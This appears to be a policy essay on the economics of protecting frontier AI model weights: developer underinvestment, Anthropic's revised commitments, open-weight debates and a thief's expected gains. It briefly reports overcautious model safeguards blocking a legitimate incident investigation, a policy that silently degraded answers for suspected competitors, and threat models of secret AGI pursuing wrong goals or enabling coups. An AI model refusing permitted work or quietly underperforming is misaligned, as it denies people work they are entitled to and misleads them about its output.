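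The same ceiling applies to the exponential curve in the worked example. Spending as a share of expected loss is ln(x)/x, where x = p0·L/k, and this ratio peaks at 1/e when x equals e, about 2.7. With no extra spending, the developer expects to lose $600 million (30% of $2 billion). It spends $179 million, about 30% of that loss, and would spend no more than $221 million whatever the value of k. The $409 million that would be best for society is 68% of the developer's own expected loss, far above the ceiling, but only 7% of society's expected loss of $6 billion. A company can therefore follow Gordon and Loeb's rule perfectly and still leave the public badly exposed. They worked out what was best for the company, so a country can't use their 37% to decide how much protection it should want.

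The ceiling also depends on developers being able to buy protection in small increments. If protection came as a single block that did nothing until fully paid for and then removed the risk entirely, the developer would pay up to its whole expected loss of $600 million. Society would pay up to $6 billion, and the developer would not buy a block priced between the two. Some SL5 measures look more like this block than like the smooth curve. A physically isolated data centre, for example, gives little protection when half built.

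In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy (2026) describes another way a developer can underinvest, using a cost curve mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's. One company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, which bear the cost when the model misbehaves. The supplier still gains from making the model safer, because its customers will pay higher fees for it. But the two sides bargain over the fees and the customers keep part of the gain, so the supplier may invest too little. Competition, by contrast, generally leads the customers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

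Tsoy studies minor errors that more training data can reduce and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the paper has no figures for theft. Its mechanism still applies to business customers. A bank might pay more for a model whose weights were safe, but the developer will count only the part of the bank's gain that it can recover in fees. It cannot charge for the benefit to people who buy nothing from it, such as the hospital's patients.

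### Protection among rivals

A developer's best choice also depends on how well other companies protect themselves. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal (2003) called this problem interdependent security and illustrated it with airlines. An airline can screen every bag its own passengers check and still lose an aircraft to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that does not screen. The greater this risk, the less the first airline gains from its own screening.

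Suppose a measure costs c and removes a probability p that a company loses L through its own systems. A partner without the measure adds a probability q of the same loss. If the partner has bought the measure, the company gains by buying it whenever c is below p·L. If the partner has not, the company gains only when c is below p·(1−q)·L, because it may suffer the loss anyway. With p at 30%, q at 20% and L at $2 billion, these limits are $600 million and $480 million. At a price of $500 million, each company gains by buying the measure only if the other buys it too, so they may both buy it or both go without.

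Ladish gives the F-35 fighter aircraft as an example of an attack through partners. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's designs, and Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure companies in the project and used that access to reach others. For an AI developer, the partner could be a cloud provider that stores copies of the weights or a contractor with access to its systems. The American government had strong reason to protect the designs and still failed, so the prospect of a large private loss would not guarantee that a developer protects its weights successfully.

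Thieves can also choose among developers, and a thief who fails at one has reason to try another with a similar model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to securing their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments, though they may still have good defences. In the extreme case, every theft that the first developer prevents succeeds at the second. The additional $230 million in the worked example would then save the first developer $90 million and lose the second $90 million, and it would not benefit the public.

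Developers may not always spend too little on security, because a company that is harder to rob than its competitors can divert thieves to them, which gives it an additional private reason to invest. That reason disappears when the thief wants one particular unreleased model, and the investment does little for the public when the thief can get a similar model elsewhere. Diversion therefore weakens the case for demanding more from a single developer and strengthens the case for a minimum that applies to all of them. Ladish doubts that even a universal SL5 mandate would bring every company up to standard, so he would prefer fewer companies.

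Competition over speed, by contrast, gives developers a reason to protect less. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) notes that tighter access controls and restrictions on research data could slow development while companies compete to build more powerful systems. Part of the harm from such a delay is falling behind rivals, which would not happen if all developers were delayed by the same three months.

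Suppose that the whole cost of delay in the worked example is business lost to rivals. Each developer then spends $110 million on security. Because they all slow down equally, none loses business, and each faces a total of $310 million in security spending and expected theft losses. If they all spent $179 million, that total would fall to $279 million. But a developer that raised its spending alone would pay $69 million more for security and lose another $69 million to delay, while preventing only $100 million in expected theft losses, so none will raise its spending first. Developers in this position have a selfish reason to want a rule that binds all of them. The rule they would choose would still set spending well below $409 million, and it would not slow competitors in other countries.

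### Commitments that changed

Nevo treats developers' published commitments as evidence that they do not plan to secure their systems robustly. When he wrote, Google DeepMind planned to raise security only to SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. He found no concrete security commitments from OpenAI, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. OpenAI's later governance framework lists specific controls, so his criticism of OpenAI is partly out of date.

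Anthropic publishes dated descriptions of its policy revisions, so its conduct is easier to check against the theory than that of most companies. In May 2025, about a week before activating its ASL-3 standard for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The excluded group covers employees with access to the systems that process the weights, and outsiders do not know how many people that is.

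The timing matters because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also restated the company's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. If Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4 needed the older standard and that the company could not meet it, the policy would have required Anthropic to hold the model back, and narrowing the standard removed that possible obstacle.

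This is the kind of change we would expect if the external-cost argument is right. A developer cannot easily guard against its own researchers without getting in the way of their work, and the country gets much of the benefit of stopping a foreign spy. But Anthropic may instead have decided that it had promised something no company could deliver. Its August 2026 risk report says that no frontier developer can yet stop such insiders. A narrower promise also does not prove that the company spent less on the problem.

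The other, larger change concerns the commitment in Anthropic's original policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company's main justification was a collective action problem, in which the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and a company that slows down alone falls behind without removing the danger.

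Julia Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that it had hoped for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

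Anthropic's explanation is close to Nevo's argument about competition, and the company knows the pressure first-hand. The explanation is also convenient for Anthropic, which keeps selling models. A company that stops training gives up its competitive position, but it can keep training and guard its weights better while giving up only some money and speed. Anthropic's reasoning therefore supports dropping a promise to stop, but has little bearing on how much a developer should spend on protection while it continues.

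People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity argues that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The employee concedes that readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself. Commenters on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong discussed an older description of such commitments, which included a promise to delay development "if needed". One of them thought it would be odd to read that as excluding a delay that rivals did not share. The same description included a warning that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce across the board.

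Even on the employee's account, a customer or government that relied on the pledge was depending on how Anthropic's competitors behaved. The pledge also covered many dangers besides theft, so its removal is only indirect evidence about weight security. Anthropic's decision to keep the ASL-3 protections is more direct evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the announcement of the new version, credits the old policy with pushing the company to build stronger safeguards and with encouraging other developers to adopt somewhat similar standards within months. If that is right, competition does not always weaken protection, since rivals also copied the safeguards.

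Anthropic kept the protections it had found feasible and gave up the promise that could have put it at the greatest disadvantage in a race. Its record therefore fits the prediction that a developer will adopt some protections and then stop. But this is only one company, and Anthropic may be more willing than others to spend on security.

Four months later Anthropic (2026) proposed legal obligations for the developers of the most capable models. These developers would have to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them, publish the results and answer to a government agency with the authority to act. A developer might back such rules because it already does much of what they require, or because they would cost smaller rivals more. It might also want protection that it would pay for only if its competitors had to pay too.

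## The view that the strictest protection is the wrong aim

People who trust developers to protect their weights and those who want laws requiring it agree that better protection is worthwhile. Others doubt that SL5, or anything close to it, is the right goal. Some think a determined state would steal the weights anyway, or that a developer could prevent this only by falling behind its rivals. Advocates of open weights think society gains more when developers publish models than when they keep them private. Other critics fear that strict secrecy would give a few companies and their government too much power. These three arguments are independent, and each has its own answer.

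### Keeping out a determined state

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage uses the half-joking term "security doomers" for people who think that developers cannot protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. He rejects the view but finds it reasonable. An attacker has many possible ways in and needs only one to work, and states can spend enormous sums. Stuxnet, the cyberattack that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost around $1 billion.

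According to Brundage, strict security harms a developer more by slowing its work than by adding to its spending on equipment and salaries. Fewer people can work with the weights, researchers hear less about one another's results, and some may leave for a competitor with fewer restrictions. In early 2025, he thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival. Some traditional measures could destroy the lead they were meant to protect. For example, if American developers required every employee to have a security clearance, they would lose many of the foreign researchers they depend on.

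If a developer leads by m months and security slows its progress by a fraction d, a rival moving at the developer's old pace catches up after m/d months. A three-month lead would last six months with a 50% slowdown and two and a half years with a 10% slowdown. A law that slowed every American developer equally wouldn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others, but Chinese developers would gain ground on them all.

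Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who defended the company's decision to drop its pause commitment, makes a similar argument in a personal capacity. He wrote in February 2026 that if the best-resourced states made model weights a top target, the measures needed to protect them would seem "incompatible in any near term with being a high-velocity AI development company". Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that, within two years, its models would reach capabilities for which the old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

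Karnofsky also doubts that the weights should be a security team's first priority, although he still considers them extremely important. To meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on outgoing bandwidth. Karnofsky worries that this drew effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against a wider range of threats. This objection would apply even if the company could make its weights perfectly safe.

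Strict security would also slow work on making models safe. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a personal essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that the most promising safety research needs wide access to the newest models. Under strict security, researchers would wait for approval to run experiments and might be unable to export much data from them, in case the data revealed something about the weights. The author nonetheless calls the delay "a minimal price to pay" for a company whose technology might cause extreme harm. The author also thinks keeping out weaker attackers is worthwhile even if the most capable states still get in, because those states would not want terrorists to have the model either.

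Brundage's main answer to the pessimists is that developers should concentrate on protecting the weights and accept that many research secrets will leak. Unlike ideas, weights cannot leak in conversation, and hardly anyone needs to handle them directly. Customers and most of a company's own researchers can use a model by sending it requests, without access to the weights.

He compares weights with the secret keys that underpin secure websites. The most important keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while people all over the world rely on them. The comparison shows that something can be strictly protected and still heavily used, but it is a weaker guide to the cost, because a key is a short number that can stay inside one tamper-resistant device, whereas a frontier model runs on large numbers of chips. In 2024 RAND was still recommending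 that somebody develop a comparable device for AI models.

Brundage thinks good design could make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it, and he asks for this rather than perfect security. But this standard becomes harder to meet as training becomes more expensive. If a model costs $3 billion to train, a state could spend $1 billion on stealing it, the most RAND assumes for a single operation, and still save money.

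He concedes that companies cannot afford such protection if each works alone and tries to protect everything. He would therefore reserve it for the few models that need it and share the cost of developing it. Governments and philanthropists could pay for research on confidential computing, and for free software that lets employees query and fine-tune a model but not copy it. Jeffrey Ladish was also hopeful, saying in his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that the problem requires no new fundamental science. The SL5 task force that Thiergart co-leads set itself a three-year deadline.

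Karnofsky and Brundage may both be right. Karnofsky doubts that a company can become secure against states within two years without slowing down, while Brundage wants investment now so that the protection costs less later. Their disagreement matters most if the models that need this protection are built before it is ready.

Protection could also change how hard countries compete. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a forum post, suggests that secure weights might encourage countries to race to build advanced AI, because winning is worth more if the loser can't steal the winner's model. The post presents this effect as plausible rather than likely. The opposite is also plausible, since a leader whose model nobody can steal has more room to slow down for safety tests.

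### Publishing models instead of guarding them

In July 2026 parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, after the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong one called Kimi K3. On 24 July a group of American and foreign companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), in which they asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. AI News (2026) counted about two dozen signatories that day, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although both offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Microsoft eventually closed the list at more than 270 signatories, which included Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, but not Anthropic itself.

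The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. Outside researchers can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. The signatories admit that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

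For example, OpenAI's models had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems. The company tried to analyse the attack with commercial closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work. The safeguards mistook the investigation for an attempted attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hugging Face used open models instead. The case is good evidence that defenders benefit from models they can run themselves, but weaker evidence that they need the most capable models to be open, since the open models already available were good enough.

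Many signatories would also gain financially from more open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of AI could raise its sales. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, as The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out. Anthropic has a commercial interest on the other side. The White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, so The Next Web describes Anthropic as the company that can point to a direct commercial injury. These interests don't show which side is right about defenders and attackers.

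Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, perhaps in secret, and this worry does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks. Open weights can increase this risk, because their developer can neither monitor nor withdraw them. But a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not help, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

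Amodei proposes stricter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, help competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He disputes that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argues that in biology an attacker with a capable model might quickly make a dangerous virus, while a defence could take years. Because that asymmetry would not apply to every field, he wants to settle the matter by testing models before release.

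The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. Such lobbying doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei's statement, because certain Chinese models can be restricted without banning all open weights. The report is more awkward for OpenAI, which had signed the letter. Amodei's proposal for tests then suffered a setback on 4 August, when the White House told leading developers that its voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

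Keeping open release legal is compatible with guarding closed weights strictly. The signatories warn that intruders can breach closed models, and they call unlawful efforts to extract value from such models a legitimate concern. OpenAI can support the publication of some models and still guard its unreleased weights. Brundage also values open models but wants the strictest protection for a few closed ones.

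Theft also provides few of the benefits of publication. When a developer publishes a model, hospitals, universities and security teams can use it, and outsiders can check it for flaws. A spy agency that steals a model has strong reason to keep it secret. A developer can also test a model before publishing it and withhold it if the results are alarming, whereas a thief may take a model before testing is finished.

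An advocate of open weights would need a further premise to show that closed weights need little guarding. One such premise is that anyone can already download a model that is nearly as good. The case against strict protection therefore depends much more on how far open models trail closed ones than on the general merits of openness.

### Secrecy and the concentration of power

Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued against secrecy in the group's April 2025 piece *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo guessed that developers typically announced a new capability three to nine months after first achieving it. He expected the gap to grow as companies tightened security and divided their staff into closed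 groups. He also expected leaders to keep AGI secret while using it to build still more powerful systems, because they would fear that announcing it would cause a public backlash and speed up competition.

Kokotajlo also expected them to bring in the White House. A president who learned about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, whereas one who was already taking part would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether to trust the system, and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. The group would consult few outside experts, because each could leak. He thinks the group would most likely end up with a system that pursued the wrong goals and mistakenly believe it was safe. If the system did work as intended, the same few people would have unprecedented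 power over everyone else.

Secrecy might not keep out the rival it is meant to stop. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project even though much of Congress didn't know about it. Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make a dangerous race worse, but he changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway.

Researchers outside the companies complain that their access is already too limited. Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, writes that universities can barely access state-of-the-art systems built on their own research, and that scientists increasingly need a private company's permission to work at the frontier. He cites an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski accepts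 that advanced AI is dangerous but thinks safety depends on many people finding and correcting mistakes. He wants a publicly and privately funded research commons with its own large computing resources.

Allies could lose access as well. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reports that in June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, and that it had already blocked foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced systems. The administration had still not published its framework for frontier models by October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether the framework would prevent developers from sharing models with foreign governments. But these restrictions concern who may use a model, as the complaints about universities mostly do. A developer can let a foreign researcher query a model without letting anyone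 copy the weights.

Kokotajlo's own proposal relies on this distinction. He would require developers to publish their best internal results on capability tests and their reasons for thinking their systems safe. He would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to models that the companies still use internally. The weights themselves would remain out of terrorists' reach. The proposal answers much of the objection, but 10,000 more users would mean more accounts for an attacker to compromise and more chances to distil a model. Some research also requires more direct access to the weights than an API allows.

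Securing model weights could also make it harder for a small group to seize power. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends strong information security that would work even against a company's senior executives. This could stop someone from secretly training a model to serve a particular person, or from running a copy without its safeguards. Strict security concentrates power if the chief executive can access the weights without anyone else's approval, but it limits what the chief executive can do if access requires the agreement of several independent people.

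In War on the Rocks, a writer who has long criticised excessive government secrecy argues that transparency alone cannot manage urgent national security risks, including China gaining a decisive lead through espionage. Publishing test results would let the public see what a model can do, but would not stop a spy from stealing it.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement between people who trust shared interests, people who want rules and people who reject the strictest protection is over two factual questions, how much a thief would gain from a stolen model and who would bear the loss. If the thief would gain little, SL5 is probably a waste of money whoever pays. The gain depends partly on substitutes, because a state that can distil a closed model or download a good open one gains less from stealing weights.

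They also disagree about how much protection would cost and, especially, how much it would slow companies down. Neither public money nor a common rule would help with measures that no company can put in place before the models that need them arrive. And unless outsiders can check what a company does with its weights, a law may produce paperwork and delay without making theft much harder.

The role of government is just as uncertain. An intelligence agency that helped developers defend their weights might want privileged access to the models and a say in who else may use them, including researchers and allied governments.

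## What stolen weights are worth to the thief and cost the owner

The cost of developing a model, a thief's gain from stealing it, the owner's loss and the harm to the public are four different amounts. If a developer spent $1 billion on a model and a rival released a better one a month later, a thief who then took the weights would gain little and the owner would lose little. An intelligence service that used a stolen model to break into foreign ministries could do great harm without the owner losing any customers.

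### Why the development bill is a poor guide

People often quote the development cost because it is the easiest of the four to estimate, but even that is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars, while Gekker and colleagues write of billions of dollars of research and development behind frontier weights. The two estimates may cover different things. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, which excluded earlier research and experiments. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, analysts put the company's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion, almost 300 times as much, but those servers also train and run other models. The full cost of V3 therefore lies between the two figures.

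Even knowing exactly what the owner spent would not show what the weights are worth. The owner has spent that money whether or not anyone steals the model, and it keeps its own copy after a theft. How much that copy can earn depends on the competition. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes the industry mathematically, assuming that an AI model loses value whenever a competitor improves, even if its own weights stay the same. A factory machine, by contrast, makes as many parts as before when a competitor buys a better one. The assumption is probably too strong where customers find it hard to switch suppliers, but it explains why past spending is a poor measure of present value.

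The training bill is a little more useful as a measure of what a thief saves by not training a similar model, but that saving shrinks quickly. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimates that the cost of training a model to a given standard falls about fourfold a year as methods and chips improve. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $500 million to match after six months and $250 million after a year. The thief's gain can also exceed the training bill, because the thief might be unable to train such a model at any price, or might care more about the time saved than the money.

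### What a thief gains

A thief gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best model it could get without stealing. It could train its own model, distil somebody else's or download an open one. In July 2026 the open-weight Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, second on the Vals AI index and first on a test of web programming, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security. Its developer, Moonshot, said that it still trailed the strongest closed models. Rankings don't measure a lead precisely in months, but these suggest that stealing a model instead of downloading a free one would not put a thief years ahead.

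Suppose the theft puts the thief six months ahead of its best alternative, and the lead is initially worth $500 million a month. If this value falls to zero at a constant rate as the alternative catches up, it averages $250 million a month, or $1.5 billion in total. The gain is therefore ½·T·v, where T is the length of the lead in months and v is its initial monthly value.

Prices give some idea of how fast stolen weights might lose value. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics. Among the models that offered the best performance for the money, the price fell by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, work that costs a customer $100 today would cost between $32 and $45 in six months. A thief that wanted to sell access would therefore face falling prices even if nobody discovered the theft.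 These figures are a weaker guide to what the weights are worth to a thief that wants to use the model itself, since that depends on how fast the thief's alternatives improve.

Owners also replace their models. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* counts Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, among the frontier models of its time. By the following August, Anthropic was running Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A thief who had copied Opus 4.5 could have trained it further but would have had to break in again to get its successors.

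**Chips.** The thief still needs chips to run the stolen model. If it has enough for only 40% of the use it wants, and every use is equally valuable, its gain falls from $1.5 billion to $0.6 billion. A thief that can put its most valuable uses first would lose less. If the value of its uses falls evenly from very high to zero, the best 40% provide 64% of the total, or $0.96 billion.

The shortage of computing power would be much worse for some uses. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on around eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek has in total. Even with a perfect copy of the model, DeepSeek could have run at most about an eighth of that workload, and only by stopping everything else. A thief could rent more chips, but the cloud company might notice the stolen weights on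 its machines.

Researchers disagree about how much these running costs matter. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to hide weights in a chip's memory, claims that a competitor could serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost and wipe out the original provider's advantage. Ord expects running costs to be high if developers improve their models mainly by letting them compute for longer on each task. In his scenario, training stays at about the scale of GPT-4 while the computing used for each task grows a hundredfold, so the thief's running costs would be much higher than the training cost it avoided.

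A shortage of chips can also make the copy perform worse. By Ord's rule of thumb, using ten times the computing per task improves results about as much as using five times the computing in training. A thief with only a tenth of the owner's computing per task would therefore get results like those of a model trained with a fifth of the computing.

Ord wrote in early 2025, when developers seemed to be struggling to get more from larger training runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing in 2026, put growth in the computing power used to train frontier models at roughly fivefold a year, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau. Ord also considers that developers might use long computations to make better training data. The weights would then contain the benefit, and a thief would get it without paying for those computations. *CloakLM*'s claim is still too strong, since a thief that wanted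 to serve millions of users would need many chips, though one that wanted a few thousand answers about a weapon or a software flaw would need hardly any.

**Know-how.** Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that stolen weights give a thief a model it can use at once, whereas stolen research methods help it build one model after another. Weights reveal some of the methods behind them, but a thief that takes only the weights might have to keep stealing to get newer models. It would also need engineers who could run the model efficiently. If they took two months to get it working, the thief would miss the months when its lead was worth most. The remaining four months would be worth $667 million, less than half of the original $1.5 billion, or $267 million if the thief had enough chips for only 40% of its desired use.

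**Unreleased models.** In an informal blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee thinks the most valuable model to steal is one that its developer uses internally to speed up AI research. In his hypothetical example, the model makes research five times as fast. A thief that got the same speedup for six months would do 30 months' work, a gain of 24 months. With a speedup of 1.5 times, the gain would be only three months. Research also needs chips for experiments, so the weights alone would probably not produce the full effect. But the thief would keep its research results after the model became obsolete, so the benefit could last much longer than six months.

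### Criminals, companies and states

The thief also has to pay for the attack, which may fail or bring a penalty. The thief's expected net gain is p·G − A − q·F, where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, G is the gain from a successful theft, A is the cost of the attack, q is the chance of a penalty, and F is the size of that penalty.

The table applies the formula to three thieves. The attack costs come from RAND's budgets for OC3 and OC4 operations, and the rival company's gain is the $600 million from the example above. The other inputs are invented to show how the calculation works.

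| | Criminal group | Rival company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if the theft succeeds (G) | $30 million | $600 million | $2.6 billion |
| Chance of success (p) | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Expected gain (p·G) | $1.5 million | $180 million | $780 million |
| Cost of the attack (A) | $1 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected penalty (q·F) | $2 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| Net gain | −$1.5 million | −$230 million | +$370 million |

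The criminal group gains least because it has good substitutes. Risky Business cites an independent evaluation that compared Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model, with Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Kimi was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A group that mainly wants help with known attacks can therefore download an open-weight model, while one that wants to find new flaws still has some reason to steal a stronger model.

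A gang might also steal a model to sell it. Banerjee guesses that a state might pay $100 million or more for frontier weights, though he doubts they are worth much if open models are only a couple of months behind. At $100 million, the gang's expected gain from a sale would be $5 million, or $2 million after costs. A state willing to buy stolen weights could therefore make theft worthwhile for criminals who have no use for the model themselves.

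The rival company gains far more than the gang, but in the table it also faces a 20% chance of sanctions that would cost it $2 billion, enough to make its expected return from the theft negative. The state faces the same expected penalty but still profits on average, because its gain in the table includes an extra $2 billion for military and intelligence uses.

Recent events suggest why a state might value a model so highly even when the model earns it nothing. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 three US bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to move faster to encryption that can resist quantum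 computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that three days later the AI companies confirmed key flaws and were working with the Trump administration to address them.

Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* links the alarm to AI models' growing ability to solve hard mathematical problems. A state with a model that could find flaws in encryption might read its rivals' new messages until they changed their encryption, and could decrypt messages it had intercepted earlier. It is unclear whether a thief could repeat the mathematical discoveries with the weights alone, since those discoveries may also have required expert guidance and a great deal of computing.

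The state's expected return depends heavily on the cost of the attack. If better defences forced it to spend the $1 billion that RAND allows for an OC5 operation, and its chance of success stayed the same, it would expect to lose $620 million.

### What the owner and the public lose

The owner's loss differs from the thief's gain because it depends mainly on how many customers leave, and a thief would find it hard to attract them. Banerjee points out that a state such as Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. If such a state offered a stolen, unreleased model to the public, the owner could release its own best model and serve it more cheaply. If the owner sells nothing in the thief's home market, it would lose no customers to sales there.

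Suppose a developer takes in $3 billion a month and keeps half of it after running costs. If it loses 1% of its customers for six months because of a theft, its profit falls by $90 million. Investigating the theft and rebuilding its systems might cost another $200 million, for a total of $290 million. If the thief could sell openly and took 20% of the customers over the same period, the total would be $2 billion. This is the private loss assumed in the earlier calculation of how much a developer would spend on security.

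Only losses that the theft causes should count. Lawfare notes that capable open-weight models are already undermining the business of the leading American developers. If customers would have left for an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 anyway, losing them is not a cost of the theft. But the loss could exceed lost sales if investors or government buyers stopped trusting the developer. A rival that sold a distilled version under its own name could also take many customers without the owner being able to show why they left.

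The public's loss also depends on how many attacks the stolen model makes possible that criminals could not have carried out with open models. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours. With so little time, defenders would struggle if a thief also had the best model for finding flaws. The post describes a similar jump in biological capabilities as plausible within six to twelve months.

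If a theft raised the chance of a $50 billion cyber disaster by five percentage points, the expected public loss would be $2.5 billion. That is more than eight times what the developer would lose if the thief took 1% of its customers. The ratio of the public loss to the developer's loss was ten in the earlier calculation, but it could be close to zero for a model with no dangerous abilities, or far higher for one that could help cause a pandemic.

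Whether a theft harms the public also depends on who counts as the public. A theft that helps China's armed forces may be a loss to the United States and a gain to China. If the thief sold cheap access to a harmless model, its customers would benefit at the owner's expense, at least until developers invested less in new models because they expected more thefts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the spread of research know-how usually hurts the company that developed it, but that people disagree about whether society as a whole loses.

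Nobody has reliable values for the most important numbers in these calculations. Developers' published prices do not reveal what a current frontier model costs to run. States do not disclose what a six-month lead would be worth to them. Because no theft has been confirmed, researchers have no past case from which to measure an owner's loss or a buyer's price. The examples show which quantities matter, but not whether a particular model is worth $300 million or $30 billion to a thief.

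### Deterring theft

Developers can make an attack more expensive and less likely to succeed. Governments can also deter thieves by raising the expected penalty, q·F. The state in the table expects to gain $770 million after paying for the attack. If it has a 20% chance of being penalized, the penalty would have to exceed $3.85 billion to deter it. At a 50% chance, the threshold falls to $1.54 billion. A government that gets better at identifying thieves can therefore deter them with a much smaller penalty.

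Prosecution works best against people the courts can reach, such as insiders and some criminals. A foreign intelligence officer who never travels to the United States has little to fear from an American indictment.

Sanctions can reach companies abroad. Just Security argues that technical defences have not changed the incentives of Chinese AI companies and will not deter them. It recommends several sanctions against Chinese firms that distil American models on a large scale, including the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it, and a new sanctions order under the president's emergency economic powers. The same measures could punish a company that used stolen weights. They would hurt most if the company still bought American chips or relied on foreign investors and customers, but a government cannot threaten it with restrictions it already faces.

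The remaining options against a state include diplomatic measures, broader economic sanctions and retaliation in cyberspace. There is little sign that existing penalties have discouraged China from hacking in general. The security company CrowdStrike found that China-related activity rose by 150% in 2024, according to The Cipher Brief, though better detection could explain part of the increase.

A government cannot punish a theft until somebody notices it and works out who did it. Gekker and colleagues write that the United States usually succeeds in identifying the source of a major cyber operation, but finds it harder to produce proof that will convince the public. The accused state can deny everything, and allies may hesitate to join sanctions.

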